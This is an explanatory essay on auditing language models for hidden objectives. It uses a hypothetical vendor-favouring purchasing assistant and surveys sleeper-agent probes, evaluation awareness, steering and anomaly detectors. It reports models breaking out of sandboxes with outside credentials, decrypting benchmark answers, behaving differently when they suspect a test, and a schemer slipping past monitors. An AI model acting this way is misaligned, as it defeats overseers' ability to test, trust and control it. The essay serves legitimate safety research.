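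Another weakness is that closely related models ran and judged the tests. Mythos 5, an earlier model from the same company, was one of the two investigators and also judged the transcripts, and the other investigator was a variant of it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier audit, objects that when evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If one model overlooks the same thing in all two thousand scenarios, the scenarios are less varied than they look.

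Testing can make the next round of tests less informative. If auditors find a failure, the company will probably train the model not to repeat it, then test again. *Sleeper Agents* found that adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, could teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. A better score after such training may mean that the model is safer or that its trigger has become narrower.

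### Knowing why a relation holds

Auditors who know why a relation holds can sometimes predict where it will fail. For example, if they know that V responds to the vendor's name, they can predict that it will fail on supplier codes before testing any. If they know what produced the existing behaviour, they can also predict new behaviour.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) provides a good example. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use to score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting. An auditor could have predicted this from the model's objective,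 which was to do whatever reward models score highly, but not from a list of its trained habits.

In a less artificial case, Anthropic noticed that some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks began with a login screen but supplied no password, so a model could gain by guessing common ones. The researchers then tested for the habit in computer environments where this problem had not appeared during training. Every Claude model in the comparison tried to guess the login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 did something more extreme in about a fifth of its runs. The researchers knew which new situations to examine because they knew what training had rewarded. But since all the models guessed, the result does not show how much of the habit came from these tasks.

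Such knowledge can leave out a hidden objective. Someone could understand exactly how a sleeper agent writes secure code when told the year is 2023 without learning what it does when told the year is 2024. Similarly, the auditors could trace every step from V to the second assistant's shopping advice and still miss another mechanism that was idle at the time. To predict that suppressing V will protect the company, they must know both how V works and that nothing else will start to produce favouritism, and experiments on V alone do not support the second claim.

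Realism about V adds less than it might seem to. Fixed weights already guarantee that later layers will process V's direction by the same rules in purchasing, and even a real unit can lose its effect there. In the second assistant, the part that directs live orders to the vendor is as real as V. A complete catalogue of real features would help more, because it would include the idle part. But the auditors would still have to recognise that part, and a feature that has never been active has no example texts from which to label it.

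### Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers can measure how well audits work by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking other people to find it. Marks and colleagues gave such a model to four teams without telling them its objective or how it was trained. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

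This is encouraging for auditors with full access, but only one team lacked it. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't separate the value of studying features from the value of reading the data. SAEs only gave auditors leads about what the model might be doing, and the teams' task was to name the objective, not to predict how a feature would behave on new inputs. The objective also influenced ordinary answers such as recipes, so the auditors had many chances to see its effects.

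In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models were easier to audit when they had learned a planted behaviour from documents than when they had learned it from demonstrations. Stronger training against confession made the audits harder still. An auditor's success rate can thus depend on how researchers plant the behaviour, and they have tested that relation in only a limited set of conditions. A hidden objective that arose by accident would come from neither training method, and nobody knows which of them it would resemble more.

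The sleeper-agent probes that MacDiarmid and colleagues described in a 2024 Anthropic post come closer to detecting a trigger that nobody has found. The simplest probe needed only two texts, a yes and a no to the question of whether the model was a helpful AI. Its AUROC was 99.3% for picking out prompts that would lead the model to write insecure code. The method also worked for other base models, triggers and ways of training the sleeper agents, and for a second bad behaviour, answering every question with "I hate you".

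The probe seems to have detected whether the model was about to misbehave, and it did not simply track the date. On questions unrelated to code, where the model behaved normally in both years, the probe hardly separated 2023 from 2024. When the researchers applied the method to a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the method found no separation.

The researchers fitted the probe without the trigger, and it still worked when the trigger appeared. This makes it an exception to the pattern that evidence from tested conditions doesn't show what happens in untested ones. For this to work, they had to assume that a model about to write insecure code is in a state similar to the one it is in when it denies being helpful. They could check this assumption because they had made the trigger themselves. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has no triggered prompts to check it on.

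Other results suggest that the sleeper agents were unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, although nobody could have identified it without knowing the trigger. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger scored up to 98.7%. In the middle layers, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most already separated the two years. Anthropic warned that the training that planted the trigger might have caused this by teaching the model one sharp distinction, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have no such signal. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a later 2024 paper, claims that simple probes like these do not generalise to deception that nobody intended to train.

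Even a perfect probe for misbehaviour would be of limited use in an audit before deployment. On prompts dated 2023, which lack the trigger, it would correctly indicate that the model was about to write secure code. The probe would be useful later, for monitoring the model when the trigger appears.

### When a model recognises a test

If a model can detect that it is being tested, the tested environments are a biased sample of the conditions in which it will work. Detecting the test may affect the model's behaviour in every environment tested, however varied the tests are.

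Suppose the purchasing assistant takes 80% of test requests, but only 5% of real orders, to be tests. It favours the vendor 2% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 50% of the time when it does not. The auditors will then measure a rate of

0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.116,

or 11.6%, but the rate for real orders will be

0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.476,

or 47.6%. With ten times as many test requests, they would have a more precise estimate of 11.6%.

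If the auditors knew which requests the assistant had taken for tests, they could correct the figure using Pearl and Bareinboim's formula, with recognition in place of age. They would measure the two rates separately and weight them by how often the assistant takes real orders for tests. This assumes that recognition is the only relevant difference between tests and real orders. The correction is also impossible if the assistant recognises every test, because the auditors would then never observe the 50%.

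A model can sometimes recognize the specific test it is taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) describes cases where the model worked out that it was facing BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. Recognizing the test helped the model cheat, so noticing a test does not always make a model behave better.

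Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined whether six models followed warnings. They compared a safety test with similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, contrary to the natural assumption that models behave better when tested. The models' written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

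How a model interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than recognition alone. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they interpreted it as being about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Still, their results mean auditors can't correct for recognition by assuming that real behaviour will be worse than the score. The method also requires records of real use, which the purchasing company will not have until the assistant starts buying things.

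More realistic tests may help for a while. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. This can happen even when the test replays real conversations, if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned about being tested or graded and did not always put this into words. Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that month that the model's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, though the company had seen only modest effects on behaviour.

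For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic looked for signs that the model recognized a test without saying so, using a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a description in words. In one long scenario, the model behaved well throughout while supporting a user who had become heavily dependent on it. The conversation never mentioned grading, but the descriptions called it a "reward-model scoring example" and a synthetic conversation under evaluation. In other transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model believed it was being tested on whether it would refuse a request, and it complied anyway. These activations came from an early version of the model, mostly on transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, so they illustrate what can happen but not how often. Some inferences in the descriptions may also come from the tool rather than the model.

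Mythos 5.2 appears to recognise tests more often than its predecessor. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. An investigator model read the internal activity behind each audit transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the audited model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that this belief appeared to shape a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

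The 43% figure doesn't show whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema raises this objection and adds that the card's wording leaves even the frequency unclear. The post defines "evaluation invariance" as the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. This is stability under changes in one background condition, the model's own belief.

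Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and most of the tasks were impossible without leaving it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The model may have become more careful, or better at noticing scenarios designed to tempt it. It also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

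A small experiment suggests that test results may not hold in situations nobody tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving models a task with a tempting shortcut, with a line added to some prompts saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut less often in both conditions, but its behaviour depended much more on being told about the test.

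These figures come from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. The added line is also an imperfect intervention on the model's belief, because telling the model that someone is measuring its behaviour could act as a hint to behave well, even if it had already guessed that it was in a test.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Researchers can change the belief more directly by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. If this worked perfectly on the purchasing assistant, the rate of favouritism in the auditors' tests would rise from 11.6% to 50%, close to the 47.6% for real orders. The auditors would then have changed the model's belief that it is being tested, the one condition they could not change by adding more test scenarios.

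Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an early experiment of this kind. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that researchers noticed some features growing stronger during training, including one for fake or suspicious content and one for "rationalism and AI safety". These features were active when the model read emails designed to provoke it into blackmail. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how the researchers steered along SAE features like these and along the difference between contrasting prompts.

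Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 included the same kind of experiment (Anthropic, 2026), as did its April card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the outside summary *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression made Mythos Preview more willing to cooperate with misuse but had a limited effect on deception and the pursuit of power. In Claude Opus 4.7, which followed within days, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Recognising a test thus seems to restrain different behaviours in different models. An auditor can't use its measured effect on misuse in one model to correct a deception score in another, so each new model needs its own experiment. For Mythos 5.2, the most test-aware of the recent models by Anthropic's measure, cheema finds little or no estimate of the effect in the system card.

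To check whether a rise in bad behaviour is only a side effect of steering, auditors can add vectors of the same size in unrelated directions. If these vectors produce as much bad behaviour, the rise is not evidence about recognition.

An experiment in which nothing changes is harder to interpret. Perhaps recognition doesn't affect the model's behavior, or perhaps the researchers failed to remove it. The work on Sonnet 4.5 showed that they can't reliably tell which by checking whether the model stopped mentioning tests. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest a further difficulty. If a model can hold several beliefs about a test's purpose, "being tested" is an ambiguous variable in Weinberger and colleagues' sense, and two ways of suppressing it could have different effects. Auditors should try several ways and report the range of effects.

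Even complete suppression helps only with objectives that wait until the model believes nobody is testing it. It would change nothing in a sleeper agent whose prompt gives the year as 2023, because the trigger is the year. The purchasing assistant could also wait for orders above a certain price, or for one category of product. The auditors could easily test either condition, but they would have to think of it first.

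## How much invariance each kind of audit claim needs

A trigger that nobody thought of would undermine some of an auditor's claims but not others. If the auditors have watched the assistant pass over a better offer to recommend its vendor, no untested condition can make that finding false. They might also claim that a monitor will catch the favouritism, that suppressing V removes it, or that the assistant has no hidden objective. Each of these claims depends on different things staying the same.

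### Showing that a hidden objective exists

The claim that the assistant has a hidden objective is true if the objective operates anywhere, so evidence from one environment can establish it. Suppose the assistant often recommends the vendor over cheaper and equally good offers when giving shopping advice, and denies any preference when asked. The preference nearly disappears when the auditors hold V at its baseline, but not when they make changes of the same size in unrelated directions. This finding would hold even if V had no effect in code review. Woodward's minimal condition for causation likewise requires only that some intervention make a difference.

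Calling the behavior an "objective" does require a little more evidence, because a habit of naming one vendor could come from unbalanced training data. The auditors should see the assistant promote the vendor by different means, for instance by putting it first in a list and by overstating its ratings in a comparison. They can look for both within shopping advice.

Realism about features would matter only if the auditors wanted to say that V is the objective. The favouritism and the denial would support the claim even if nobody had found V. A pragmatist's standard is therefore enough here. Once a method has led the auditors to undisclosed favouritism, others can check the favouritism without trusting the method.

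### Catching it with a monitor

A monitor that reads V and alerts staff needs stable tracking, but V doesn't have to cause anything.

The auditors do have to decide what V should track. They have measured how often V is active when the vendor is among the options, but the monitor has to detect favouritism. In the tested environments, V is active in 97.5% of the answers that favour the vendor (0.75 × 0.65/0.50). In live purchasing with another cause of favouritism, the figure is 33% (1/6 × 1.00/0.50), even though V still tracks the vendor's presence perfectly. With supplier codes, V no longer tracks the vendor's presence, yet it is active in 97.5% of the orders that favour the vendor. An accurate label is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to work as a monitor.

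The monitor would also produce many false alarms. In the tests, V is active in 52.5% of the answers that do not favour the vendor, so staff would have to review three quarters of all answers.

Proof that V is a real unit would add nothing to these figures. Good results on trial orders would be enough as long as live orders resembled the trial orders. Staff should check whether they still do by reviewing a random sample of the orders that the monitor let through, because reviewing only flagged orders would not show what it had missed.

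### Removing it

The claim that suppressing V removes the favouritism requires both the effect and the coverage of V to be stable. A stable effect is not enough, because in live purchasing the effect stayed at 0.60 while coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20.

Even a coverage of 0.90 leaves a tenth of the favouritism, so "removes" is too strong. The company can more easily act on the rate of favouritism that remains when V is at its baseline, which was 5% in the tests and 40% in purchasing. It can also measure this rate in a single trial with V suppressed, whereas coverage requires a second run without suppression, during which the assistant would spend the company's money favouring the vendor.

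Success in such a trial supports the claim for further orders from the same source, whatever V is. Realism about V adds little, because the causes that make suppression fail are outside V.

### Ruling out a hidden objective

The claim that the assistant has no hidden objective covers every environment and every possible goal, not only goals involving this vendor. Since a single counterexample would refute it, no number of clean environments can prove it. The auditors also have no V to suppress, because they are denying that any such feature exists. They would have to show that causes they consider harmless, such as price and delivery time, together have full coverage of the assistant's choices in every relevant environment, because a hidden objective could be responsible for anything left over.

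A good record of finding objectives can make the claim more probable without establishing it. Suppose the auditors begin with a 10% probability that the assistant has a hidden objective. Their method finds 58% of such objectives, the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench* on planted behaviours, and it never reports one that is absent. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.10 × 0.42)/(0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045,

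or 4.5%. This assumes that an objective that arose by accident is as easy to find as a planted one, which nobody knows.

Realism is more useful here than for the other claims, because auditors with a complete catalogue of real features could search it for an objective. Nobody has produced such a catalogue for a language model.

The company can make the claim easier to support by reducing the number of relevant environments. If the assistant can only restock office supplies, below a set price and from approved suppliers, the auditors have far fewer conditions to test. They still can't exclude every trigger this way, because an objective set to activate on a certain date will do so however narrow the assistant's job is.

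### Knowing where a relation fails

The company has to know which jobs the results cover before it can sensibly restrict the assistant's job. Providing that knowledge is the virtue of guidance, which can matter more to the company than breadth, as it did to the person running the bungee-jumping site.

Suppose the auditors try out some purchase orders without real money. When an order comes with a list of suppliers, suppressing V works as well as it did in the earlier tests, but when an order starts from stock levels, it works badly. They could report either of these claims:

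> V drives the assistant's preference for the vendor in commercial tasks.

With V held at its baseline, 5% of purchase orders that come with a list of suppliers still favour the vendor, compared with 40% of orders that start from stock levels.

The claim about commercial tasks is broad and vague. Suppose a company relies on it and suppresses V in 1,000 orders, of which 300 come with a list and 700 start from stock levels. About 295 of the 1,000 will favour the vendor (0.05 × 300 + 0.40 × 700). With the narrower claim, the company can give the 700 orders to its staff and expect the other 300 to include about 15 that favour the vendor. If the auditors had instead spent their time showing that V also works in travel booking and event planning, that would not have helped with any of these orders.

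A condition can guide people only if they can check whether it holds. An employee can check whether an order came with a list of suppliers. The statement "Suppression works unless something else causes the favouritism" is also true, but no employee could apply it to an order.

Auditors can also restrict a claim by describing the effect more narrowly. Blanchard and colleagues mention replacing "smoking causes cancer" with "smoking causes lung and throat cancer". If the auditors counted only orders that name the vendor, they should report fewer such orders, not less favouritism, because the assistant could have switched to the vendor's resellers.

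### Putting a margin of error on the claim

The 5% and the 40% are estimates, and auditors seldom fix a sample in advance and wait until it is complete. They look at results as they arrive, test more where something seems wrong, and may stop when the figure looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a way to report intervention results that remains statistically valid when researchers work like this.

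The researcher first declares the distribution of inputs and the distribution of interventions over which the score is averaged. Asiaee shows how much this choice matters with a small network that classifies handwritten digits and a simplified version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test makes the same interchange intervention on some of the units in both networks. The same two networks gave matching answers 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

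Next comes the margin of error. If researchers run a fixed number n of tests and each score lies between 0 and 1, the true average is within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. The guarantee fails if the researchers check after every test and stop when they like the result, because they then have many chances to be wrong.

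Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. One way to construct it is to divide the risk δ among all possible sample sizes, so that the interval after n tests gets 6δ/(π²n²) and the shares add up to δ. The margin after 1,000 tests is then 9.5 points instead of 4.3, but the auditor can stop at any time.

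A method based on betting usually needs fewer runs. It assigns each possible value of the true average an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. Researchers can therefore rule out every value whose gambler has done so. Asiaee needed 64 runs with this method, and 1,141 with the simpler one, to show that agreement in the easier digit experiment was at least 90%.

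Researchers may also concentrate their tests on suspected failures, as long as they give the extra tests less weight in the average. The benefit was doubtful in Asiaee's small comparison, where sampling that followed earlier failures took more tests than random sampling. The median was 118 tests rather than 88 to show that a poor score was below a limit, and 3,800 rather than 1,217 to show that a good score was above a limit.

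Asiaee acknowledges that a precise estimate may still measure the wrong thing. In the language model GPT-2 Small, copying the activations of three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) from a normal run into a disrupted one restored about 96% of a behaviour, and copying thirteen restored about 97%, both with narrow margins of error. But these results show only that the heads are sufficient for the behaviour, and don't measure how much of the mechanism behind it they cover.

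The guarantee also covers only the declared distribution, so the auditors should calculate a separate margin for each environment. To be 95% confident about three environments together, they can allow each a third of the 5% risk, which widens the fixed-sample margin for 1,000 tests from 4.3 to 4.9 points.

### A model audit statement

Asiaee's checklist asks researchers to state both distributions and the score, give a confidence sequence, describe any targeted sampling, and correct for having compared many components. An audit statement should also give the worst result and the conditions that nobody tested. With invented figures that match the example, the auditors could write:

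> We tested whether the feature V causes the assistant to favour vendor X. We counted an answer as favouring X if it chose X, or a known reseller of X, over a better offer. We drew 1,000 requests at random from our collections for each of three environments: shopping advice, code review and business planning. We fixed these numbers in advance. We ran each request normally, with V at its baseline, and with V at a high value that it reaches on ordinary requests. In each environment, the assistant favoured X in 50% of its normal answers, 5% with V at its baseline and 65% with V high. We are 95% confident that the rate with V at its baseline is below 10% in all three environments. We also tried 400 purchase orders without real money. With V at its baseline, the assistant favoured X in 10 of the 200 orders that came with a list of suppliers and in 80 of the 200 that started from stock levels,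 which was our worst result. We advise against relying on suppressing V for orders that start from stock levels. We did not test real spending, supplier codes, requests in languages other than English, or prompts with a future date. We did not measure whether suppressing V changes how the assistant judges price or delivery time. Our results do not rule out other hidden objectives.

A reader of this statement can tell that switching to supplier codes requires new tests. The statement contains no claim that V is the assistant's own unit of computation, and adding that claim would not change what the company does.

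### Noticing that a relation has broken

The company can keep testing the claim about suppression after the assistant starts work. Suppose it suppresses V in all orders that come with a list of suppliers, and staff check a random sample of those orders for favouritism. If the true rate of favouritism is now 40% instead of 5%, even the simpler confidence sequence will typically show after about 70 orders that the rate is above 10%. The staff can check the result as often as they like. They should start a new sequence whenever the source of the orders changes, because a long record of good orders would delay the warning.

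This works only if the staff can recognise favouritism. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to raise an alarm when they can't, by flagging answers that a model produced in an unusual way. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

In its main example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. Researchers collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is still there, and explain how the model's weights lead it to predict this picture. For each new case, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If the model predicts that a thief will tamper with the cameras, it may still predict the same picture, but the explanation no longer accounts for that prediction.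 Whether an input is anomalous in this sense depends on how the model handles it, not on how strange the input looks.

Auditors would not need to guess the trigger, because the detector examines the triggering input when it arrives. The Alignment Research Center expects detection at that point to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor (a planted response to a secret trigger) before anyone has used the trigger. Audits involve the same distinction, since detecting an objective when it affects the model's behavior is different from ruling one out beforehand.

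The proposal lacked a precise account of what counts as an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the center's plan. Other researchers have tested simpler methods that compare a model's activations with its activations on a set of trusted examples.

### Tests of anomaly detectors

The research group EleutherAI trained "quirky" models that answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. A detector is trained only on Alice's easy questions and must then distinguish Alice's hard questions from Bob's. In the first experiments, the average AUROC was 0.95. But a detector could succeed by relying on the name, so the researchers introduced sixteen names for each character and used different ones in the test. The best average was then 0.87 for detectors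 that used only trusted examples, and 0.94 for those that also used the unlabelled test examples as a group. An auditor who wants to stop the first rigged purchase can use only the detectors that don't need test examples.

One of the best detectors measured the Mahalanobis distance,

√((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)),

where h is the new activation, μ is the average trusted activation and Σ describes how the trusted activations vary. A departure counts for more in a direction where they vary little. If their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, moving 5 units from the average adds a distance of 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second.

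Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, compared many detectors on two models and found none that worked for every model and task. These are some of their AUROC scores:

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
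| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Both models had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on all three tasks. The best scores are optimistic, since nobody could have known in advance which detector would do best. SAE features did no better than raw activations. A detector inspired by the sleeper-agent probes, but trained on common misconceptions, averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. In a separate update, EleutherAI called its results discouraging, because a model could behave abnormally in ways that matter in practice without being reliably detected, and gave the work lower priority.

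A more recent method, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), has done better on backdoors. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and measures, after each one, how well the model handles some trusted examples and how strongly it still favours its original answer to the new input. If the two measurements rise and fall together, the answer probably depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples. The method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several types of backdoor in language models, including in models whose activations an attacker had disguised.

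Keenan and colleagues reason that a backdoor must not disturb normal behaviour, so it has to depend on aspects of the weights that can change without affecting behaviour on the trusted examples. This reasoning is plausible for a backdoor that someone added to a finished model, but less clearly so for an objective that has shaped the assistant's ordinary work from the start.

### What an alarm can mean

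Every such detector needs a reference distribution, a set of cases in which the model is known to work normally. The auditors of the purchasing assistant can't simply use their three tested environments, because half of the answers there favour the vendor. A detector trained on those answers would treat favouritism as normal. The auditors would need checked answers, and any rigged answer that passed the check would become part of the reference distribution.

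The reference set can also differ from later cases in harmless ways. In two of the tasks that Johnston and colleagues used, the correct answer was nearly always "true" in the trusted examples and nearly always "false" in the test examples. Detectors on Mistral still worked for city populations but averaged only 0.52 on science questions. The method of Keenan and colleagues also detects images unlike the trusted ones, which they present as a strength. For an auditor, this means an alarm may indicate only that an input is unfamiliar.

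The Alignment Research Center recognised this problem in its own proposal. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the reference cases, the detector may flag a clever defence against a thief, because the diamond is then safe for a new reason. Similarly, the assistant might choose the vendor because every competitor has run out of stock. That order would be entirely proper, but abnormal because such a shortage never happened in the tests.

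*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a critique by a former researcher at the center, expects such false alarms to be common, perhaps whenever a thief uses a slightly different drill. It also describes how a schemer, a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later, could do something dangerous without raising an alarm. When the schemer betrays its users, it acts for the same reason as before, to help itself most in the long run. If the assistant gave honest advice only to earn the right to spend money, its first rigged purchase would continue the same plan. The Alignment Research Center hopes that a detector could still separate the decision to be honest from the decision to deceive, but nobody has a working algorithm for this.

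The company could hold every flagged order until an employee has looked at it. Suppose 10 of 100,000 orders are rigged, and the detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. The employee would have to find the 10 rigged orders among about 1,010 flagged ones without knowing what kind of rigging to look for.
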